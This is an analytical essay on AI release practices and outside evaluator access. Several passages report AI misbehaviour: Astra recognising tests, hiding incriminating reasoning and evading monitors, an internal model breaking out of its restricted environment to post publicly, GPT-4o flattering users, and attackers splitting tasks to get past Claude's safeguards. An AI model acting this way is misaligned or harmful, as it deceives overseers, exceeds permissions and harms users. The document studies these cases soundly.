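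Tests often miss failures simply because they are too small. Suppose a failure occurs at random once in a million conversations. The chance of it appearing at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n.

The last column of the table assumes that users report only one failure in every hundred.

| Conversations | Chance the failure occurs | Chance that someone reports it |
|---|---|---|
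| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 3 million | 95% | 3% |
| 300 million | Almost 100% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in *k* conversations, a developer needs about 3*k* conversations, or three million for a one-in-a-million failure. Few laboratories could read that many, but a popular product reaches that number quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation a week, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 500 times in the first week.

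Developers can find some failures before public release by replaying real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 18,000 tasks, but only about a 5% chance of including one that occurs once in a million.

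The calculation suits failures that are rare, independent and visible. Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong folder after an unusual error message. This rarely happens, it doesn't depend on what happens to other users, and the person who loses the folder will notice.

Some harms appear only after months of use. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot over six months may have had 200 pleasant conversations with it, none of which looks like a failure. Developers could not detect this dependence from launch-day conversations, even if they had a million of them. People may also fail to report a harm because they like what is causing it, as with flattery.

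Attackers choose their prompts deliberately. A jailbreak that almost no ordinary user would stumble on can work every time for someone who knows it, and that person can share it. In one of its tests, OpenAI therefore gives an attacker a fixed number of attempts and passes the model only if it resists all of them. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would get through 63% of the time.

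A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes wrote in its reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor its work. If recognising a test changes what a model does, even ten million test conversations may give the wrong failure rate. Public use would give a better estimate if the developer could see what the model was doing. But Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

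### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

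OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model when users gave its answers a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's published rules for the model discouraged flattery, but the company had no specific test for it before release. Results from its other tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

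The sampling problem does not explain this mistake. The flattery was common enough for people to notice within days, so a few dozen conversations would probably have exposed it to anyone looking for it. OpenAI had already run a smaller trial and misread the result. The public release added many people who complained.

The new model exposed ChatGPT's users to harm. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Someone who really had an eating disorder could have received the same answer, and restoring the old model would not have undone its effect on them.

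After the episode, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It also realised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a change from a year earlier that only real use could have shown. But *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI noticed blatant flattery in three days, but a milder version that gradually made people more dependent might not have produced any complaints.

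### Bing and Galactica

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing, starting with people on a waiting list. Within days, some of them published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It also told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft found that these responses tended to occur in sessions of 15 or more questions. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day, then raised the limits slightly four days later.

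Microsoft learned from public use that people wanted to talk to a search engine at length, and that the model became erratic when they did. Public use helped here more because the conversations varied than because there were many of them. Suppose that 1% of conversations are long and that one in 20 of the long ones goes badly. A tester who deliberately holds 100 long conversations has a 99% chance of seeing the problem, but no number of short ones would reveal it.

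A smaller trial had produced a warning in November 2022, when a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about rude replies from an earlier version of the chatbot, then called Sydney. Microsoft apparently did not act on the complaint before the February launch. As far as anyone knows, the preview did little lasting damage, because Microsoft could impose limits on everyone at once. The people harmed were mostly users who had a disturbing conversation.

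Meta learned much less from Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and other technical texts. It put a public demonstration online on 15 November 2022 and removed it two days later, after users had shown that Galactica wrote authoritative-sounding nonsense, such as invented references and a history of bears in space. Meta already knew the model could make things up and had warned users of this on the website.

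If one answer in ten contains a serious error, 30 questions have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one. A few scientists could have asked that many in an afternoon. The demonstration mainly damaged Meta's reputation, though it also harmed anyone who believed a false answer. Removing the website only partly reversed the release, because Meta had also published the model's parameters, which remained available.

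### Catching spies in the product

Public use is hardest to replace for learning what determined attackers will do. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. The company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm, and had split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

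Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. When it published its findings in November, some security researchers complained that it gave too little technical detail for others to check them.

Hired testers could have shown beforehand that splitting up an attack got past Claude's safeguards, but not that a particular group was running a campaign or whom it had chosen to attack. A pilot would not have revealed this either, because spies would not sign up and explain their plans.

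But Anthropic learned this through attacks that harmed organisations that may never have used Claude, and the attackers had Claude only because Anthropic had released it. The detection therefore supports release only to the extent that the group would otherwise have done similar damage with a model nobody was monitoring. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic would have had nothing to detect. A developer also knows only about the campaigns it catches, so a list of detections cannot show how often its monitoring fails.

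### OpenAI's position after Astra

OpenAI still defends iterative deployment. On 20 July 2026, the same day it linked its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its experience with the long-running model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests could anticipate every behaviour. 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) reports that Altman repeated the argument at a *New York Times* conference on 18 November. He called the year's break-ins lessons and said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe.

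Those incidents happened during OpenAI's internal work, so they are poor evidence for releasing models to the public. They do show that developers learn from failures outside their planned tests. Such failures can occur without customers, since OpenAI's long-running model produced several while only a limited number of staff were using it.

OpenAI now does more of its learning before release. Astra had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and the company then restricted how it was deployed internally for a period. OpenAI says this experience shaped the safeguards it launched for the public, including a monitoring system based on its internal one. It still learns from customers, because some of its safety tests use difficult conversations from its public products. For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI started with a small group of testers.

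OpenAI had overruled its expert testers on GPT-4o, but its researchers' concerns were enough to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). Altman told CNBC that the model was only slightly worse on some safety tests and that OpenAI held it back largely out of extra caution, as reported in Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*. A company that relied mainly on public use to find problems would probably have released the model.

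On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing successive capability thresholds, as summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI had already allowed for this change, writing in 2023 that the balance of benefits and risks might shift against continuous deployment, and in 2025 that it might limit a risky model to trusted users or release only its outputs. It still holds that real use teaches developers things that tests can't, but it now demands more evidence before public release.

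### Harms that nobody can take back

Withdrawing a model prevents new failures but doesn't undo earlier ones. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million conversations, users hold 100 million conversations a day, and the developer takes five days to notice and withdraw the model. By then 500 failures have occurred. If each one wastes an hour, the damage is small compared with the benefits of a popular product, but if any one could help someone release a dangerous virus, even a one-day response would be too slow.

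An incident in OpenAI's internal trial shows how quickly a small action can become permanent. Staff asked the long-running model to work on a public contest in training a small language model, and told it to report results only on an internal messaging service. But the contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model broke out of its restricted environment to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody was hurt, and the information was useful, but OpenAI could not have taken it back if it had been dangerous.

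Learning from public use also raises the issue of consent. People who use ChatGPT have accepted its terms, though few would say they had volunteered for an experiment. The organisations attacked through Claude Code had not agreed to anything. When a developer releases a model to learn from its use, it keeps most of the benefit, while strangers may suffer some of the harm.

Developers could instead be required to write a safety case before deployment, as examined in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Writing one still requires knowing how AI models fail, and some of that knowledge comes from use. A workable compromise is to write the safety case for a small release, where a failure would do limited damage, and use the results as evidence for or against a larger release.

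### Pilots, hired testers and rewards

Developers can learn some of what a public release would show them from pilots with volunteers. OpenAI first offered both GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT in private trials, and after the GPT-4o episode it planned an optional "alpha" phase before some launches for people who wanted to give feedback. If 5,000 volunteers each had 20 conversations, there would be a 95% chance of seeing any given failure that occurs about once in 33,000 conversations. That would be more than enough to catch problems as common as GPT-4o's flattery, provided that someone acted on the complaints.

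A pilot can also be better than a public release at detecting slow harms. The developer can follow volunteers for six months and compare them with similar people who didn't get the model, but after a public release it has no comparison group. The main weakness of a pilot is that its volunteers may not represent the public. Enthusiasts are easy to recruit, but children and people in crisis are hard to include ethically, and criminals will not behave normally under observation.

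Hired testers look for failures deliberately, so an expert who suspects a weakness may find in an hour what ordinary users would encounter once in a million conversations. Testers can also examine a model that the company doesn't intend to release. The four outside evaluators that OpenAI agreed to admit in November are Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for a secure workplace on the company's premises, conflicts of interest and publication. But testers can only look for failures they think of, and before 2025 OpenAI's own experts had discussed the risk of flattery but hadn't built a test for it into the release process.

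Rewards attract people with more varied ideas. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a new set of filters on a demonstration version of Claude. In about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them completed every level of the challenge, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in rewards. The challenge tested the filters on a large scale, at little risk to anyone who wasn't taking part.

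Rewards work best when a person can recognise and demonstrate a failure, so they work well for jailbreaks but poorly for emotional dependence. They also depend on people wanting the reward more than they want to use the attack. A state-sponsored group with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, so a developer will usually learn about the group only by monitoring a model the group can already use.

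## What outside researchers lose

When a developer says a model is too dangerous to release, or that its safeguards work, outsiders can check the claim only if they have some access to the model. The developer sets the terms of access for the testers it hires and may give none to anyone else, including university researchers who doubt the results. What outsiders need depends on the claim. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot flatters its users, but checking how often a model misbehaved in a company's own tests requires the company's records.

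### Levels of access

Black-box access lets a researcher send a model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its parameters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to the model's training data, code, documents and internal test results.

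| What the researcher has | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system card | Whether the developer's figures fit its conclusions | Whether the figures are right |
| Queries to the public version | That a failure exists, and roughly how common it is | Rare failures; whether the model or a filter refused |
| Queries without filters, plus the model's written reasoning | What the model can do without safeguards | Reasoning the model doesn't write down |
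| Output probabilities | How likely a particular answer is, even a very rare one | Other wordings of the same answer |
| Retraining | Abilities that safety training has hidden | How the model produces them |
| Parameters and internal activity | Some of the causes of the model's behaviour; its weakness to stronger attacks | Which training decisions led to a fault |
| Training data, code and internal results | Whether the developer's tests were sound | How the model behaves in new situations |

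Output probabilities save a lot of work. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose a forbidden answer opens with four tokens, each with a probability of one in ten. The model will produce that opening once in 10,000 attempts on average. A researcher with black-box access needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, while one who can see the probabilities can calculate the rate by multiplying the four together. But this calculation covers only one wording, and the model may have hundreds of ways to give the same dangerous advice.

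Retraining matters most for claims that a model can't do something. When the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, tested early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI, it found no sign that the model could survive and spread on its own. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the centre's warning that it would have to test and retrain the final version before anyone could make a reliable judgement.

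### What queries miss

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access because queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, since a model has too many possible inputs to try them all. Their example is a model that might change its answers to suit a user's politics. With queries alone, an auditor can compare answers to conservative and liberal users and hope that the pattern holds. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to tell the two kinds of user apart from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference, though a better classifier might still detect it.

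White-box access also makes attacks stronger. An attacker with the model's parameters can calculate, rather than guess, which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer. Researchers made some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on an open-source model and then trying them on the closed ones. Outsiders can therefore learn about a closed model from an open one if the two are similar enough.

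Researchers who study a system through queries can also confuse one part of it with another. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, for example, the response doesn't show what the model itself would have done.

Casper and colleagues' paper had three authors who worked for Apollo Research, whose own evaluations would benefit from wider access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more modestly that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that black-box results at least reflect how the system behaves in practice. The two positions are compatible, because one query that gets past a safeguard can refute the claim that it always works, but confirming that claim takes much more.

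*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites newer experiments in which researchers altered models' internals and exposed dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts had missed. The paper also treats time as part of access. The European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

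### Replication and hosted access

Scientists trust a result more when independent researchers can repeat it. If only a developer and the examiners it chose can study a model, nobody else can check the developer's safety claims. For example, Altman said that GPT-6.1 Astra was only slightly worse on some safety tests, but independent researchers can't repeat those tests because OpenAI has withheld the model.

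Publishing the parameters would solve this problem, but the developer could never withdraw them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. The developer's safety tests would not apply to a copy altered this way.

In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed a compromise called "structured access", in which the developer hosts the model and controls the interface through which people use it. Ordinary customer accounts already work like this, but researchers need to see more than customers do. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that could let researchers run almost any analysis on a model but not copy its parameters. Researchers could also develop a test on a mock model and submit it for the developer to run on the real one, or work in a secure room at the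 company. On-site access has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person.

Hosted access can still leak secrets. Someone with enough output probabilities can infer parts of a model's design, and some internal measurements might let a researcher reconstruct its parameters. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. These risks seem manageable, since a developer already trusts its employees with the same secrets.

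Hosted access can preserve most of what researchers could learn from a model's parameters. The harder problem is that, under structured access, the developer still decides who can study the model and which tests they can run. It can also retire the version they studied, and then nobody can repeat their work.

### Who could study Mythos Preview and Astra

Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, were among the few outsiders able to test Mythos Preview properly, and CAISI tested it with the outer safeguards off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the two institutes' tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as examples of deeper access than most outsiders get. According to Mosk, some academics also evaluated Mythos Preview, but independent bug hunters could use only public models.

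Glasswing's partners had the model for months, but Anthropic had given it to them to find flaws in software, so they had no particular reason to check Anthropic's claims about the model itself. A model in limited release can have many outside users and still get little outside scrutiny.

Astra was easier to study after its public release because anyone with an account could query it. But OpenAI restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber functions, so most researchers could not test the abilities behind its Critical rating. Before a release, outside researchers need the company's invitation to test a model. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of risks including hacking, laboratory planning and deception. A company can also withdraw these invitations, as Anthropic did in July when it halted external cybersecurity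 evaluations.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in the journal *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The model predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, including drugs. *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code, but DeepMind provided only a description of the method and a website where people could run ten predictions a day. The website offered only a short list of small molecules, so academics could not use it to check one of the paper's most important claims, about how well the model predicted the binding of new drugs.

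About a thousand researchers signed a letter of protest. Roland Dunbrack, who helped write it, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. *Nature*'s editors replied that they had considered biosecurity, among other things, and that they wanted companies to publish research that might otherwise stay private. DeepMind soon doubled the daily limit to 20 and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. On 11 November it published the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the parameters.

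The delay lasted 187 days. Even at the higher limit, one account could have run at most 3,740 predictions in that time, and a laboratory that wanted to screen 10,000 combinations would have needed 500 days. Meanwhile, other groups rebuilt the model, and by September the Chinese company Baidu and the American start-up Chai Discovery had both released versions. These gave researchers alternatives to DeepMind's model, but the teams spent months reproducing something that already existed.

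Withholding the model probably gave little protection, and only briefly. Scientists could already download RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a less accurate program for similar work, and the replicas appeared within about four months. DeepMind also had a commercial reason to withhold the model. Pushmeet Kohli, one of its research leaders, said DeepMind had to balance access against Isomorphic's ability to develop drugs.

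In 2025, outside researchers tested AlphaFold 3 and several of its replicas and found a weakness that anyone choosing drug candidates with these models needed to know about. The models predicted drug binding much less accurately when a case differed from those in the training data (Škrinjar et al., *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*).

### Protection for uninvited testers

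Even a researcher with an account may not be free to test a public model. Many developers' terms of service forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, which safety researchers need to make. The image company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its generator reproduced frames from films.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, or close their accounts. Since criminals could pose as researchers, an independent body could decide who qualifies, or hear appeals against account closures.

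*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed that researchers report flaws on a standard form, that developers accept reports about more than conventional security bugs, and that a central body pass each report to everyone it might affect, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. A standard form might also have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the Amazon researchers' jailbreak was. If the form had asked what older models could do with the same prompts, both sides could have started from the same evidence on marginal risk.

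These protections make public models easier to study, but they don't help with a withheld model, because researchers have no account to test it with.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan immediately, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day.

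Anthropic admitted six METR employees in October. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explained that it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors. OpenAI announced its own programme in November. Its arrangement with Apollo Research differs from Anthropic's with METR:

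| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves staff in advance; Apollo can ask for others |
| Withheld information | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
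| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, but METR is the only evaluator with the highest of its three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, has the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's team is not allowed to share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

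OpenAI's terms are stricter about the use of what employees say. Apollo can't publish something it learned from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but makes it hard to use a warning from an employee who has no documents.

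In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors could read its internal messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. The terms support him, because they let assessors talk freely only to approved employees, and an employee under the same restriction would have trouble doing most jobs.

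METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will choose what to investigate within agreed limits. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

METR has used non-public evidence to check companies' claims. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report. In another project, several developers gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Outsiders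 can therefore study a withheld model in some depth, but their readers may not see all the evidence.

Time has been a serious limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. If they had spent all 18 of their combined working days reading the 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators acknowledged how much they had relied on AI.

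### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company admitted pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but a firm that wants more contracts still has a reason to soften its criticism.

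METR is in a stronger position, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but Gyges argues that it isn't independent enough. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave.

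Friends can still be honest reviewers, and few people outside these circles know enough about the most advanced models to assess them. The right to publish also gives METR some independence, because Anthropic would attract attention if it expelled an evaluator that had just criticised it. But the company could choose a friendlier evaluator next time with less notice. A public body that assigned evaluators and paid them with fees from the whole industry would remove that option. It could also admit academics no company would have invited.

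### Checking one claim

OpenAI reports in its system card that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. An outsider doesn't need every kind of access to check this claim.

Outside researchers can't verify the figures in the system card by reading it, because they can't see how OpenAI got them. With public accounts, they could give Sol and Astra a new set of tasks. If Sol misbehaved in 1% of these and Astra in 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But this would test a different claim from the one in the system card, because the tasks would be different and the public versions have other safeguards.

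An outside researcher needs records of what the models did in the simulation, which runs the monitor flagged and what counted as serious to check OpenAI's own claim. In an invented example, each model does 54,000 tasks, and the monitor flags 540 of Sol's runs and 270 of Astra's. The researcher reads all 810 flagged runs and agrees with the monitor about each one.

The monitor may also have missed some misbehaviour, particularly by Astra, which was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. The outsider therefore reads a random sample of Astra's unflagged runs. If they find no misbehaviour in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or about 540 missed cases, enough to make Astra worse than Sol. If they find none in 3,000, the limit falls to about 0.1%, or 54 missed cases. Astra's total would then be at most 324, or 60%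 of Sol's 540. The outsider doesn't have to read Sol's unflagged runs, because any misbehaviour there would only make Astra look better.

At ten minutes each, these 3,810 runs would take 635 hours, or about 20 working days for four people. The researchers would have to draw the sample themselves and confirm that the runs came from the version of Astra that OpenAI released. OpenAI could let them do this in a secure room, without giving them the model's parameters or letting them retrain it. They would need more access to find out whether Astra behaved well only because it recognised the simulation, since they would have to run new experiments on the model and probably examine its internal activity.

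## Effects on public trust

Whether people believe a company can differ from whether they should. The public may lose trust in a careful developer that explains itself badly, or come to trust a careless one because of its good publicity.

Ideally, people would trust an AI company about as much as its conduct deserves, because trusting it too little or too much can cause harm. If software firms don't believe a company's warning that attackers will soon have better tools, they will repair their products later than they should. If people believe a company too readily, they may give its model access to their files without asking how well it has been tested.

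A developer can withhold a model and still publish a lot about it, or release a model and publish almost nothing:

| | Detailed safety information | Little safety information |
|---|---|---|
| **Released** | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek's model |
| **Withheld** | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |

Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't selling. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it named the general problem but published few details.

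### Restraint as a costly signal

People who think restriction earns trust usually point to the sales a company gives up. Any company can claim to care about safety, but one that didn't mean it would be less willing to lose sales for it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls such acts costly signals, which it defines as statements or actions that will bring the sender political, reputational or financial losses if it backs down.

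CSET describes four kinds of costly signal. A company can bind itself with a public commitment, spend money at the start that it can't recover, pay in instalments later, or pay upfront and recover some of the cost over time. Withholding Mythos Preview looks most like paying in instalments, since Anthropic gave up the sales from a public release each month. Anthropic also bound itself a little by saying that better safeguards had to come before a public release.

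Bayes' rule shows how much such a signal should change someone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a company puts safety first. A company that does would withhold a dangerous model 80% of the time, and one that doesn't would do so 20% of the time. If the company withholds the model, the chance that it puts safety first rises to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%.

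If withholding the model also brings useful publicity, a company indifferent to safety might do it, say, 60% of the time. Withholding the model would then raise the chance that the company is sincere only to 47%. These figures are invented, but withholding is always weaker evidence of sincerity when an insincere company has its own reasons to do it. Anthropic's decision is therefore good evidence of sincerity only if the company gave up money for the sake of safety and outsiders can check what it said.

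In October 2026 Amodei responded to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had accused Anthropic of wanting only to win the race to superintelligence. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February but did not offer one to the public until its safeguards were ready four months later, in June. *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also defended the company's record by citing its refusal to serve firms under Chinese control.

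Four months probably overstates the delay, because developers need some time to test any finished model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only 63 days before it released Fable 5. It was also selling its Opus models throughout, so it lost only the extra money customers would have paid for a better model. That was probably a lot, since Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus 4.8.

Calvin's complaint was about Anthropic's whole record. He listed nine things, including huge spending on computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, and changes to its safety commitments. He argued that if OpenAI had done the same, Anthropic's staff would have called it proof of greed. That is a fair test, and one expensive delay does not show that Anthropic passes it.

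According to NDTV, Amodei has also said that Anthropic had a version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, but held it back until March 2023 to avoid starting an arms race and lost the market lead as a result. This earlier decision is harder to dismiss as publicity because Anthropic had no public product to promote at the time.

### The publicity charge

The AI newsletter The Batch wrote that the Mythos announcement came "right out of OpenAI's early playbook", referring to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Its article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, said that Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". The article argued that Anthropic had little to lose by creating a buzz while it prepared a commercial version, as long as Mythos Preview was better than its competitors.

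Some of the same people were involved in both decisions. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Jack Clark, who made OpenAI's public case for withholding GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic, and that Amodei led the team that built GPT-2. They may have learned in 2019 that warnings attract attention, or they may have believed for seven years that some models need a cautious release.

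The accusation also predates Mythos. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* observed that many of the industry's most vocal critics would agree with David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, that Anthropic's warnings are self-serving because they make AI companies seem more powerful and valuable.

Anthropic did not entirely choose when the public learned about the model, though. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that a data leak had revealed its existence in March. After that, Anthropic could not stay completely silent, but it could still have announced the model more quietly. Nolan also noted that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before it released Fable 5. A company preparing to sell shares benefits from seeming to have the most powerful model, and then from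 selling it.

Anthropic's stated reason for withholding Mythos Preview was that people could use models like it to attack the software behind banks, hospitals, power and transport. Anthropic announced that the model had found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities, but 99% of them were still unrepaired at the time and the company had not said how many had been confirmed, so readers had to take the number on trust. Expert checks and outside tests later supported much of the warning. The danger was therefore real enough to explain the decision on its own, though Anthropic may also have wanted the publicity.

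### Was computing power the real reason?

Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who would want it. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that this suspicion grew as Anthropic's services became less reliable and outside analysts questioned how large an advance the model was. Anthropic said its only motive was safety.

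Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that White House officials asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. They seem to have feared that malicious people would use the model's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

Prices also fit this explanation. After using their free credits, Glasswing's members paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 cost 60% less, at $10 and $50. A company short of computing power might charge a high price at first and lower it when it has more, but Anthropic may also have made the newer model cheaper to run.

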